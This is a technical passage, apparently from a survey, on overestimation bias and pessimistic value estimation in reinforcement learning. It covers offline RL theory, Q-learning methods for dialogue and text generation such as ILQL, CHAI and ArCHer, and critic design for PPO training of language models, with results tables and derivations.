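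The same idea works for sequences of decisions. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), split the loss of an offline algorithm into three parts. These are optimization error, the uncertainty that any algorithm would face on the best policy's path, and a spurious correlation that arises because the same data produce both the estimates and the policy that maximizes them. A valid penalty at every bootstrapping step removes the spurious correlation. Chen, Chi and colleagues build on this work to show that, up to logarithmic factors, a pessimistic algorithm needs on the order of SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) logged steps to come within ε of the best policy. S is the number of states, and C now measures how much more often the best policy visits a state and action than the log does. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

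Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why the two directions of error differ so much. Whenever someone picks the policy with the highest estimated value,

loss ≤ min over policies of (best true value − estimated value) + max over policies of (estimated value − true value)

The first part is small if at least one good policy's estimate is not far too low, but the second is small only if no policy's estimate is far too high. Underestimating 999 poor policies by 10 points does no harm, while overestimating one of them by 10 can lead to choosing a policy up to 10 points worse. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks come close to this worst case, because poor policies vastly outnumber good ones and a log contains little information about most of them.

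A penalty shifts the error from the second part to the first. If p is the strength of the penalty, from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (a full confidence penalty), the bound adds 1 + p times the uncertainty of a good policy and 1 − p times the uncertainty of the most uncertain policy. At p = 1, the most uncertain policy no longer affects the bound, but the weight on the good policy's uncertainty is twice what it is at p = 0. Buckman and colleagues conclude that the best setting is generally in between.

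These results guarantee that the learned policy will be nearly as good as the best policy that the log covers well. If the log contains no good behaviour, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The proofs also assume that the penalty exceeds the estimation error. A penalty based on visit counts in a table can ensure this, but one based on the disagreement of an ensemble of neural networks can't, as the aligned critics on the Hopper log show.

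### Three remedies that look alike

Double Q-learning corrects selection bias, a lower confidence bound penalizes uncertainty, and CQL keeps the policy near the data. All three usually lower a value estimate, so they are easy to confuse, but they behave differently even in simple cases.

| Case | Double Q-learning | Lower confidence bound | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state has only one action, and the log contains it four times | No change | Much lower | No change |
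| The log becomes 100 times as long, with the same proportions | Less to correct, as the errors shrink | Penalty a tenth as large | Same penalty |
| The policy favours an action that makes up 1 per cent of a log of a million | Almost no change | Slightly lower | Much lower |

CQL avoids having to measure uncertainty, but the last two rows show the drawback. Its penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on how many times the log contains it, so with a fixed strength c it continues to discourage a rare action even when there are enough data to estimate its value accurately. Buckman and colleagues similarly prove that algorithms that penalize distance from the logged behaviour may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, and that with a strong enough penalty they only imitate the log. A penalty on uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. It also works better on mixed logs.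 If someone adds many random actions to a few expert demonstrations, imitation gets worse, while a confidence bound still favours the expert's choices.

Penalizing distance from the data helps when the critics share an error. If every critic overrates the same unlogged action, the minimum of their estimates stays too high. CQL still lowers that action's value because it compares the policy's actions with the logged ones, rather than comparing the critics with one another. Similarly, the KL penalty in language model training penalizes distance from a reference model, regardless of how certain the value estimates are.

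Taking the minimum of several critics both removes selection excess and penalizes uncertainty, in proportions that depend on the setting. When Q₁ has picked the action and the critics' errors are independent, the minimum mostly removes the selection excess. When the action is fixed in advance, there is no excess to remove, so the whole 0.56σ reduction is a penalty for uncertainty. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the minimum to remove selection excess, and An and colleagues enlarged the ensemble to penalize uncertainty.

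## What happened when Q-learning for text adopted these fixes?

In text, Q-learning can take a maximum over tens of thousands of tokens. Dialogue researchers also had good reason to train offline, because testing a half-trained chatbot on people is slow and can expose them to bad behaviour. Both conditions make overestimation more likely, so from 2019 onwards researchers borrowed methods from robot control that keep value estimates low. They mostly judged the results by task scores and human ratings, which don't directly show whether the estimates were too high.

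### Dropout in place of a second critic

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a log of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots. Each action was one of 20,000 tokens. The chatbots were rewarded for asking questions and for signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as laughter, positive sentiment and long replies. The critic started from the weights of a pretrained language model. This made clipped double Q-learning awkward, because it was unclear where a second, independent critic would come from with only one pretrained model.

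They used dropout instead, a technique that switches off random units in a network. They ran the target network five times on the same text, with different units switched off each time, and kept the lowest of the five estimates for each token:

target = reward + γ × maxₐ minᵢ Q′(next state, a; dropout pattern i)

If the five estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. But all five come from the same learned weights, so any error they share stays in the target. Taking the maximum over tokens also undoes much of the reduction. Suppose 20,000 tokens have equal true values and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest single estimate is then about 4.0 too high, and the highest of the five-pass minima is still about 1.2 too high.

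Their other fix was a KL penalty against the pretrained model p, which they called KL control. One version, Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum in the target with

log Σₐ p(a) exp(Q(a))

where Q(a) leaves out the penalty for token a itself. This soft maximum gives little weight to tokens that p considers unlikely. If p spreads its probability over many tokens whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the result is only about σ²/2 too high, or 0.5 at σ = 1.

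Crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a log about three times as large and 80 new raters. The table gives the sum of the five ratings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the 2020 study.

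| Chatbot | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Q-learning with the dropout minimum | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
| Q-learning with KL control | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| Ψ-learning with KL control | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| Language model without reinforcement learning | not listed | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

Taking the minimum lowered the total score by 0.84 in the first study and raised it by 0.68 in the second, both within the margins of error. In the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues credit it with a modest gain in fluency, but in their results the fluency rating fell from 2.85 to 2.15. KL control helped far more in both studies. Even so, every bot trained by reinforcement learning in 2020 scored below the plain language model. The trained bots repeated themselves more, which the researchers attributed to the small log.

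The ratings can't show how much of the damage came from overestimation. The plain Q-learning bot asked a question at every turn and filled all 30 available tokens with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The reward function gave credit for question words and question marks, so even a perfectly accurate critic would have favoured questions. Jaques and colleagues' 2019 study did not compare the critic's estimates with the rewards the bots later received.

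### CHAI and the choice of candidates

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) takes the maximum over fewer options. Its bot sells second-hand goods in a bargaining task based on Craigslist advertisements, and each action is a whole reply with a price. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model supplies a stored set of five replies for each logged turn, and the target uses the critic's highest estimate among them. With equally good options and independent errors, the maximum of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high, compared with 4.0 for 20,000. The five replies also resemble those the critic trained on, so its estimates for them should be more accurate than for arbitrary strings.

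They then tested one version with a CQL penalty and another that kept proposed prices close to those in the log. Each bot negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers. Revenue is the average sale price as a share of the list price, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI with proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
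| CHAI with the CQL penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with the price constraint | 79.8% | 0.65 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that combining a language model with a critic mattered far more than which of the three versions was used. The difference between versions appears larger when measured by the training reward, which was ten times the sale price for a deal and −20 for a rejection. If every failed negotiation counts as a rejection, the average reward is 2.9 without the CQL penalty and 4.4 with it.

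Most of the gain came from two rule-based buyers. Acceptance rose from 61.5 to 74.0 per cent with one and from 57.5 to 77.5 per cent with a stingier one, but changed by at most two points with the other three. The bot with the CQL penalty also settled for slightly lower prices, about 76 per cent of the list price instead of 79. These results would fit a critic that, without the penalty, had overvalued holding out for a better offer, but Verma and colleagues report only outcomes and ratings, with no check of the critic's estimates. Their study with human buyers used only the version without CQL.

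### How ILQL works

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, returned to single tokens and combined several fixes from control. Their algorithm, ILQL, adapts IQL to language models. It uses three copies of GPT-2 small:

1. The first copy learns to imitate the log and becomes the base model.
2. The second copy becomes the critic. It has three small output networks, or *heads*, on a shared transformer. Two heads estimate Q for every token in the vocabulary, and the third estimates V.
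3. The third copy is the target network, which moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update. For every logged token, the algorithm takes the smaller of this copy's two Q estimates.
4. The V head moves towards that number under IQL's expectile loss, with τ between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.
5. Both Q heads move towards reward + γV(next state), with γ = 0.99.

As in IQL, unlogged tokens never enter ILQL's training targets directly, but errors in their Q-values can still affect the text it generates. ILQL generates text by adding β(Q − V) to the base model's log-probability for each token and then normalizing. V is the same for every candidate token and cancels, so the method in effect multiplies each probability by exp(βQ) before normalizing. Here β sets how strongly the critic steers the text, and is neither the KL penalty coefficient nor the degree of pessimism.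 Suppose the base model gives a senseless token a probability of 0.0001, and the critic mistakenly rates it one unit above all the others. At β = 8, its probability rises to 23 per cent.

Snell and colleagues therefore added a CQL term to the training loss:

α × (log Σ exp Q(a′) − Q(a)) = −α × log(exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(a′))

where a is the logged token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss that trains ordinary language models, with Q values in place of the usual scores, so the term adds almost no computation. Its effect on the logged token is not pessimistic, however. Long stretches of text rarely recur exactly, so most states in a log contain a single logged token. Setting the derivative of the squared error plus this term to zero gives

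Q(a) = target + (α/2) × (1 − P(a))

where P(a) is the token's share of the exponentiated Q values. The logged token's value thus rises by up to α/2, while the term pushes all other tokens down. Snell and colleagues report that removing very unlikely tokens from the base model's output often works too, but takes more tuning.

### Wordle, picture questions and Reddit comments

In the word game Wordle, a player has six attempts to find a hidden word and loses a point for each wrong guess. Snell and colleagues reconstructed games from 214,930 results posted on Twitter. ILQL scored −2.13, compared with −2.38 for a model that imitated only the best games and −2.61 for one that imitated all the games. A version with τ = 0.5, which they call single-step RL, scored −2.23. At that setting, V follows the average logged value instead of leaning towards the best.

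An artificial dataset of games shows why favouring higher value estimates can help. A strong player makes every guess in 9 per cent of the games. In another 45.5 per cent, a second player copies the strong player's first two guesses and then keeps repeating them. A mediocre player plays the remaining games. The strong opening therefore looks bad on average, although it leads to the best games. ILQL more often gave the higher value to the best moves, while the single-step version gave higher values to the mediocre player's moves.

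The dialogue task used Visual Dialogue, a collection of conversations about pictures. The model asks questions about a hidden image and loses a point per turn until the answers make the image easy enough to identify. One variant subtracts two more points when the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and another also penalizes other uninformative answers.

| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
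|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

On the standard task, the logged dialogues were already close to optimal, so reinforcement learning could improve on them only slightly. The penalties lowered the reward for many of the logged questions, and ILQL then outperformed the methods it was compared with.

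In a third test, a model trained with ILQL on four million examples wrote Reddit comments. An automatic filter scored each comment −10 if toxic, −5 if moderately toxic and 0 otherwise. The ILQL model scored 0.0, compared with −0.74 for a model that imitated only harmless comments and −3.51 for one that imitated all comments. Human raters marked none of 164 ILQL comments as toxic, compared with 43 of 159 from the model that imitated all comments.

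ILQL achieved the perfect score at β = 32, but its comments had little variety. Their entropy was only 2.0 nats, equivalent to about seven equally likely comments. At β = 4, ILQL scored −0.47 with an entropy of 151 nats, so it was still less toxic than the filtered imitator and more varied.

For a second Reddit reward, Snell and colleagues trained on real votes and had a separate model predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether the new comments would win upvotes. ILQL's score reached 9.83 as β rose to 32. The single-step version's score fell from 6.23 at β = 1 to 0.09 at β = 8, where its critic steered it to practically the same comment every time. Like ILQL's critic, that critic used the minimum of two Q heads and the CQL term. Either it greatly overestimated the comment's value or the judging model scored it too low, and nobody collected real votes to find out which.

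### Which parts of ILQL account for its scores?

No experiment in the ILQL paper tests the effect of taking the minimum, because all the Q-learning variants use two heads. No experiment removes only the CQL term either. A variant that treats whole replies as actions omits the term and scores −5.89 on the yes/no task, but it also changes the size of an action. Snell and colleagues don't compare Q-values with the returns that the finished models collected.

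The greedy results suggest that the CQL term matters. With β set to infinity, the model ignores the base model's probabilities and always picks the token with the highest Q. On the picture questions, where α was 1, greedy choice gave ILQL its best yes/no score. On Wordle, where α was 0.0001, it scored −6.00 at every value of τ, losing every game. The single-step version failed in the same way, so the expectile's upward bias can't be the whole cause. More likely, training with almost no CQL penalty left the values of some unlogged letters far too high. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than training with and without the term on the same task would provide.

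Two of the competing methods, a token-level form of CQL and an adaptation of CHAI, give more direct evidence. The form of CQL differs from ILQL only in that its target takes the highest Q over the whole vocabulary. Snell and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for each method on the yes/no task, and the table gives the best score at each strength.

| CQL weight α | Token-level CQL, maximum over the vocabulary | CHAI, maximum over sampled replies |
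|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.08 | −5.62 |
| 1 | −7.32 | −5.57 |
| 10 | −11.76 | −8.24 |

When the target takes a maximum over every token, too weak a penalty lowers the score by nearly three points. CHAI's score hardly changes between α = 0.1 and α = 1, since the language model has already excluded most strange replies. At α = 10 both methods get worse, and token-level CQL falls slightly below plain imitation of the log, which scores −10.85. Buckman and colleagues' theory predicts this shift towards imitation. Even at its best setting, token-level CQL scores 1.75 points below ILQL. Avoiding the maximum over the vocabulary therefore seems to matter more here than penalizing it, although the scores don't measure how far off the estimates were.

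### ArCHer

A long conversation contains thousands of tokens, and a token-level critic has to pass a reward back through all of them. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) report that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of their tasks, and that they could not get token-level DQN to score at all. ArCHer instead uses a critic that evaluates whole utterances and an actor that writes them token by token.

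The critic learns off-policy from all stored conversations. Its Q estimate for an utterance moves towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next turn, and V moves towards the average Q of fresh utterances from the actor. The actor learns by policy gradient. It generates an utterance, receives the critic's advantage Q − V as its reward, and adjusts the probability of all the utterance's tokens up or down accordingly. The conversation partner doesn't need to reply during this step. According to the paper's theory, the worst-case error in the advantages is larger for a token-level critic than for this utterance-level one by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. This factor is 7.6 for L = 64 and γ = 0.95.

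ArCHer's targets contain no explicit maximum over utterances, but the actor still climbs towards whatever the critic rates highly, as in DDPG. Zhou and colleagues cite overestimation as their reason for training two Q heads and two V heads, all on one shared encoder. Unlike TD3's, ArCHer's formulas for training the critic contain no minimum. It appears only in the actor's reward:

advantage = min(Q₁, Q₂) − min(V₁, V₂)

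The V part is the same for every utterance in a given state, so it is only a baseline. The Q part makes the actor avoid utterances on which the two heads disagree. An inflated value can still spread from one turn to an earlier one, because the minimum isn't used in that step.

In Twenty Questions, the model must identify a hidden word from a list of 157 and loses a point for every question. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The claim that ArCHer is 100 times more sample-efficient is based on this comparison. ArCHer also outperformed the other trained methods on three other tasks and matched the best of them on a simple detective game. On an online shopping task, a small GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer outperformed GPT-3.5 with expert prompts.

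Much of the gain over PPO probably comes from reusing old data, since PPO discards each batch after training on it. The ablations in the body of the paper vary the amount of stored data, the critic's architecture, the actor's size and an extra token-level baseline, but not the minimum. The learning curves also show returns rather than the critic's errors. ArCHer's results therefore support using off-policy critics for conversation, but they don't show that those critics need a low estimate.

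In an offline version of Twenty Questions, the actor can't correct the critic's errors by trying new utterances. With an IQL critic and the ordinary policy gradient, the return fell to −20, the lowest possible score. Adding an imitation loss raised it to −15.3. Training the actor only on logged utterances, weighted by their advantage, gave −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games. As in the chatbot studies, keeping the actor close to the data made the largest difference.

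### A critic that writes its verdict

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single number is a poor fit for language because it doesn't explain why an action failed or how to improve it. Its critic is a language model that predicts in words how an episode will continue. The critic learns off-policy through a textual form of bootstrapping, in which the target combines a description of the next step with the critic's own description of what follows. The model then writes a critique based on several predicted futures and revises its action in response, and the policy is trained to produce the revised action directly.

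Hong and colleagues report improvements over earlier training methods on reasoning, tool use and dialogue. Because a verbal critique contains no number, an algorithm can't take the minimum of several critiques or lower their values with CQL. Overestimation remains a risk, though, because a description that wrongly predicts success can enter the target for the previous step. The policy learns from actions revised in response to the critic's feedback, so it may also drift towards actions that the critic describes too favourably. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the predicted outcomes with the actual ones.

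### Do two heads on one transformer disagree enough?

ILQL's two Q heads start from different random weights but share a transformer, training data, and targets. Nagarajan and colleagues' Atari results suggest that this much sharing causes the heads to make many of the same errors.

ILQL also takes the minimum only at logged tokens, where its two heads are likely to disagree least because training has just pushed both towards the same number. SAC-N takes the minimum at actions the actor chooses, which may not be in the log. ArCHer is closer to SAC-N in this respect, because the actor's new utterances can differ from the stored ones.

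Nobody selected the logged token for its high estimate, so the minimum in ILQL has no selection excess to remove at that point. The excess appears one step later, when the expectile loss draws V towards the higher estimates. Suppose many logged tokens have the same true value, and the errors of each head are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and independent from token to token. V is then wrong by the following amounts:

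| Correlation between the heads' errors | V's error at τ = 0.7 | V's error at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | +0.39 |
| 0.9 | +0.15 | +0.67 |
| 1 | +0.34 | +0.86 |

If the two heads are independent, taking their minimum removes most of the excess at τ = 0.9 and overcorrects at τ = 0.7. If their correlation is 0.9, about four fifths of the excess at τ = 0.9 remains. Snell and colleagues do not report the correlation, so the benefit of ILQL's second head is unknown. Researchers could find out by recording how much the two heads differ on logged and unlogged tokens, and comparing that difference with the critic's error against Monte Carlo returns.

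## Do PPO critics overestimate, and does taking the minimum help?

The Q-learning methods for text use the critic's estimates to guide what the model writes, whereas PPO uses its critic mainly to judge whether a sampled response did better or worse than expected. PPO's critic can still be wrong, but the mechanisms that push value estimates upwards when they guide the choice of actions are weaker or absent.

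### What carries over from control

Q-learning's target takes a maximum over actions, and TD3's target uses the action of an actor trained to maximize the critic's estimate. PPO's critic estimates V, the average return of the current policy, and averaging doesn't turn random errors into overestimates as maximizing does. If developers also set λ = 1 when training the critic, its targets are Monte Carlo returns, so an inflated estimate for one state can't enter the target for another.

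PPO also updates its policy differently from DDPG. DDPG's actor follows the critic's slope, which can lead it to untried actions, whereas PPO only changes the probabilities of tokens it has sampled.

Selection on errors is still possible when the policy's λ is below 1. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the end, the GAE formula can be rearranged as

Âₜ = (weighted average of later values and the final reward) − V(sₜ)

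In a token's advantage, the critic's value j tokens later has weight (1 − λ)λʲ⁻¹, and the final reward has weight λᵏ if k more tokens follow. Suppose a token leads into a passage that the critic overrates by e. At λ = 0.95, the token's advantage is too high by 0.05e if the passage lasts for one token, 0.64e for 20 tokens and 0.99e for 100. PPO then makes the token more likely, much as an actor in a control task moves towards an overrated action. But the policy now writes the passage more often and receives its real rewards, so a critic fitted to Monte Carlo returns lowers its estimate.

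GRPO has no learned critic, so there are no critic values to overestimate. When a frozen critic serves as the reward, however, no later return corrects its overestimates.

### The effect of lowering every value

The control remedy lowers value estimates, so it helps to know what lower estimates would do in PPO. The answer follows from the GAE formula alone and is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose every estimate falls by c, except at the end of the response, where the value is 0 by definition. For any token before the last, the one-step error is

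δ = (V(next state) − c) − (V(state) − c)

and c cancels. For the last token, the next value stays at 0, so the error rises by c. GAE passes this increase back with a factor of λ per token. The advantage of a token k steps before the last therefore rises by cλᵏ. The table gives the increase for c = 0.1.

| Tokens before the last, k | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
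| 10 | 0.0599 | 0.0904 | 0.1000 |
| 100 | 0.0006 | 0.0366 | 0.1000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |

At λ = 1, every token's advantage rises by the same amount. Adding a constant does not change the expected gradient, as Han and Hu's argument about baselines implies. Many implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes the constant.

At λ = 0.95, the gain depends on how soon the response ends. Suppose the policy has correctly written "17 × 6 = 102" and can either stop or add a 100-token paragraph that checks the result and ends just as correctly. Both choices have a true advantage of 0. If every value is 0.1 too low, stopping gets an advantage of 0.1 and the first token of the check gets almost none, so training favours stopping. If every value is 0.1 too high, stopping gets an advantage of −0.1 and training favours the extra paragraph. A uniform error in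 either direction therefore affects the length of the response, but not which of two equally long answers the policy prefers.

At λ = 1, the constant drops out exactly only in the first update on each batch, because PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Some implementations also average the loss over the tokens of each response, which gives a token in a short response more weight. The constant then adds the gradient of c × E[1/length] to the update, which pushes the policy towards short responses even at λ = 1.

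A real minimum doesn't lower all values equally. At each state it lies below the critics' mean by half the gap between their two estimates, so it lowers values most where they disagree. If d(s) is the reduction at state s, the advantage of a token changes by

d(sₜ) − (weighted average of d over the later states)

with the same weights as before and d = 0 at the end. For λ < 1, a token loses advantage if it leads into text on which the critics disagree. This is the caution that pessimism is supposed to provide. At λ = 1 the second term vanishes and only d(sₜ) remains. It depends on the text before the token and not on the token itself, so it is only another baseline. Taking the minimum can then make the gradient more or less noisy, but it can't steer the policy away from anything.

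### Critics that start from a reward model

The clearest evidence of a biased PPO critic shows values that are too low. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, since both networks map text to a single number. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used a critic initialized this way to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The model wrote a long chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before its answer, and a verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95 for both policy and critic, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

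A reward model is trained to score finished responses, and it tends to score a prefix lower the more of the response is missing. A critic should instead predict the finished response's score, so its estimate may be high even after one line. Yuan and colleagues plotted values and advantages by position and found that the initial critic undervalued early prefixes. Its estimates therefore rose along the response for no good reason, and each rise added to the advantages of the tokens before it. Early tokens got the most inflated advantages, which the researchers identify as the cause of the collapse in length.

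However, a bonus that depended only on a token's position would not change the expected gradient, so it would not by itself explain shorter responses. The formula for uneven reductions suggests a possible explanation. Suppose the critic's shortfall shrinks evenly from 1 at the first token to 0 at token 2,000, so that it is 0.9 at token 200. If a token ends the response there, the shortfall raises its advantage by the full 0.9. If the response instead continues for a long time, the shortfall raises the token's advantage by only about 0.01, because the critic undervalues the next states almost as much. Even a wrong answer can therefore receive a positive advantage. If the true value at that point is −0.3 and the critic estimates −1.2, stopping with a wrong answer earns −1 and receives an advantage of +0.2 instead of −0.7.

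Their remedy, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), has two parts:

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their Monte Carlo returns.
2. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps λ = 1 in its own targets, while the policy's advantages use a lower λ.

In a long response, at λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.006 in the critic's training target for a token 100 steps earlier, and practically none for a token 1,000 steps earlier. The critic would therefore learn the values of early tokens almost entirely from its own estimates for later positions.

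The paper's headline result is a rise from 5.6 to 49.0 per cent on AIME, a US mathematics competition, but the first score comes from runs with a context of 8,000 tokens and the second from a run with 16,000. The comparison at 8,000 tokens is as follows.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
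| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The improvement over PPO is still large, at 36 points, but it is harder to tell how much each part contributed. No reported run omits only the pretraining, although its length mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6 per cent with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The version without separate λ values scored 29.4, the same as the version with λ = 1 for the policy, so it appears to have used 1 for both networks. If so, it doesn't show what a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 in its own targets would achieve.

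At λ = 1, errors in the critic can't bias the expected gradient, but accuracy was 12 points lower than at λ = 0.95. The advantages at λ = 1 contain all the randomness of the final reward, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that this noise harms the policy more than the critic. Developers therefore have reason to use λ < 1, where the critic's errors can bias the gradient. But this critic's estimates for early text were too low, and pretraining corrected them by raising them. Taking the lower of two such critics' estimates would have left the shortfall in place or increased it.

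### Two critics, and the mean against the minimum

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) directly compared the mean and the minimum of two PPO critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. PPO usually trains a critic as large as the policy, and their main aim was to save memory by using critics several times smaller. With Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved on the base model, but did worse than one trained with a full-sized critic.

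Adding a second small critic and averaging the two estimates barely helped. Both critics started from the same pretrained checkpoint, with only the output heads initialized separately, and trained on the same responses, so their estimates were almost identical. In robot control, critics start from random weights and differ from the beginning.

Liu and colleagues made the critics differ by training each on a different half of the policy's 32 responses to every prompt. They didn't give the critics different prompts because one critic could then be unfamiliar with problems the other had learned, making their disagreements unstable. Splitting the responses clearly increased both the gap between the critics' estimates and the benefit to the policy. In Nagarajan and colleagues' Atari experiments, training critics on separate data also widened the gap but lowered scores. The results may differ because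 each of Liu and colleagues' critics still sees every prompt.

The finished algorithm, AsyPPO, uses the mean of the two critics for its advantages. It uses their disagreement for two other purposes:

- It ignores the advantages at the 20 per cent of positions where the critics agree most. Liu and colleagues argue that there is little left to learn there. When each response served for four updates, this raised accuracy by about 6 points.
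- It leaves out the 20 per cent of positions with the most disagreement when it computes the entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. Many of the tokens there are adverbs and interjections with no bearing on the solution. This gave about 7 points more than an ordinary entropy bonus.

Disagreement thus limits how much the policy explores, but it never lowers a value estimate. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, AsyPPO beat GRPO by about 3 points on average across four mathematics benchmarks. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics were enough to guide this policy, but one was not. Adding more critics brought no comparable gain.

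In one ablation, with an 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.7-billion-parameter critics, the researchers used the minimum of the critics' estimates instead of the mean. The mean gave better results, and they inferred that overestimation "is not a dominant issue" in reinforcement learning for language models, though it is open to question whether the experiment supports this.

The settings listed for policies of this size are γ = 1 and λ = 1. If the ablation used them, the mean and the minimum served only as baselines. Apart from clipping and the weighting by response length, neither could then bias the expected gradient, even if the critics overestimated. There would have been no inflated advantage for the minimum to correct, so its worse performance than the mean is little evidence of how common inflated values are.

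At λ = 1, the choice still affects noise, which favors the mean. Suppose two critics are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors X and Y of variance σ². The mean of their predictions has an average squared error of σ²/2. The squared errors of the minimum and maximum add up to X² + Y², and by symmetry each averages σ², so the minimum is no more accurate than a single critic. If both critics overestimate by b on average, the minimum predicts returns better than the mean only when b exceeds 0.44σ. The mean could therefore have won whether the critics were unbiased, too low or moderately too high.

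The experiment also covers only one model family and one kind of task, with a verifier as the reward and Monte Carlo targets for the critics. The listed configuration gives a single random seed. Liu and colleagues don't compare the critics' average estimate with the average return, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for DQN. Their result is a good reason to average two PPO critics at λ = 1 instead of taking the lower one, but it can't rule out overestimation in critics that bootstrap, or in methods such as ArCHer, where the actor learns directly from the critic's estimates of its utterances.

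### When critic bias outweighs the savings in noise

A critic that reduces noise but adds some bias can still be worthwhile. Its benefit shrinks as more responses go into each update, because averaging over more responses reduces noise but not bias. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In these runs, PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but estimated advantages differently.

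They describe each method by two numbers. *Alignment*, written a here, is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it equals 1 if the two point in the same direction. The *noise scale* ν is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

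a / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1.0 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 responses per batch, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,170 responses per batch, and PPO's expected cosine never exceeds 0.8, however large the batch.

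In these experiments, the policy's λ is set from the response length H by the rule λ = 1 − 1/(αH), which Yu Yue and colleagues introduced in 2025. For a response of 1,000 tokens, α = 0.1 gives λ = 0.99 and α = 1.5 gives λ = 0.9993. The final reward has a weight of less than 0.00005 in the first token's advantage at α = 0.1, but about half at α = 1.5. The critic always learned from Monte Carlo returns.

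The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with three seeds. The last three rows instead show the average of two benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent that does tasks in a computer terminal, with one seed.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
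| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Relying heavily on the critic hurts PPO only with large batches. At α = 0.1, PPO beats GRPO by about 2 points with four responses per batch and loses by the same margin with 1,024. With lighter bootstrapping, PPO keeps most of its lead at small batch sizes and matches GRPO at the largest. The critic's computation is a disadvantage at large batch sizes, but on the terminal tasks PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time.

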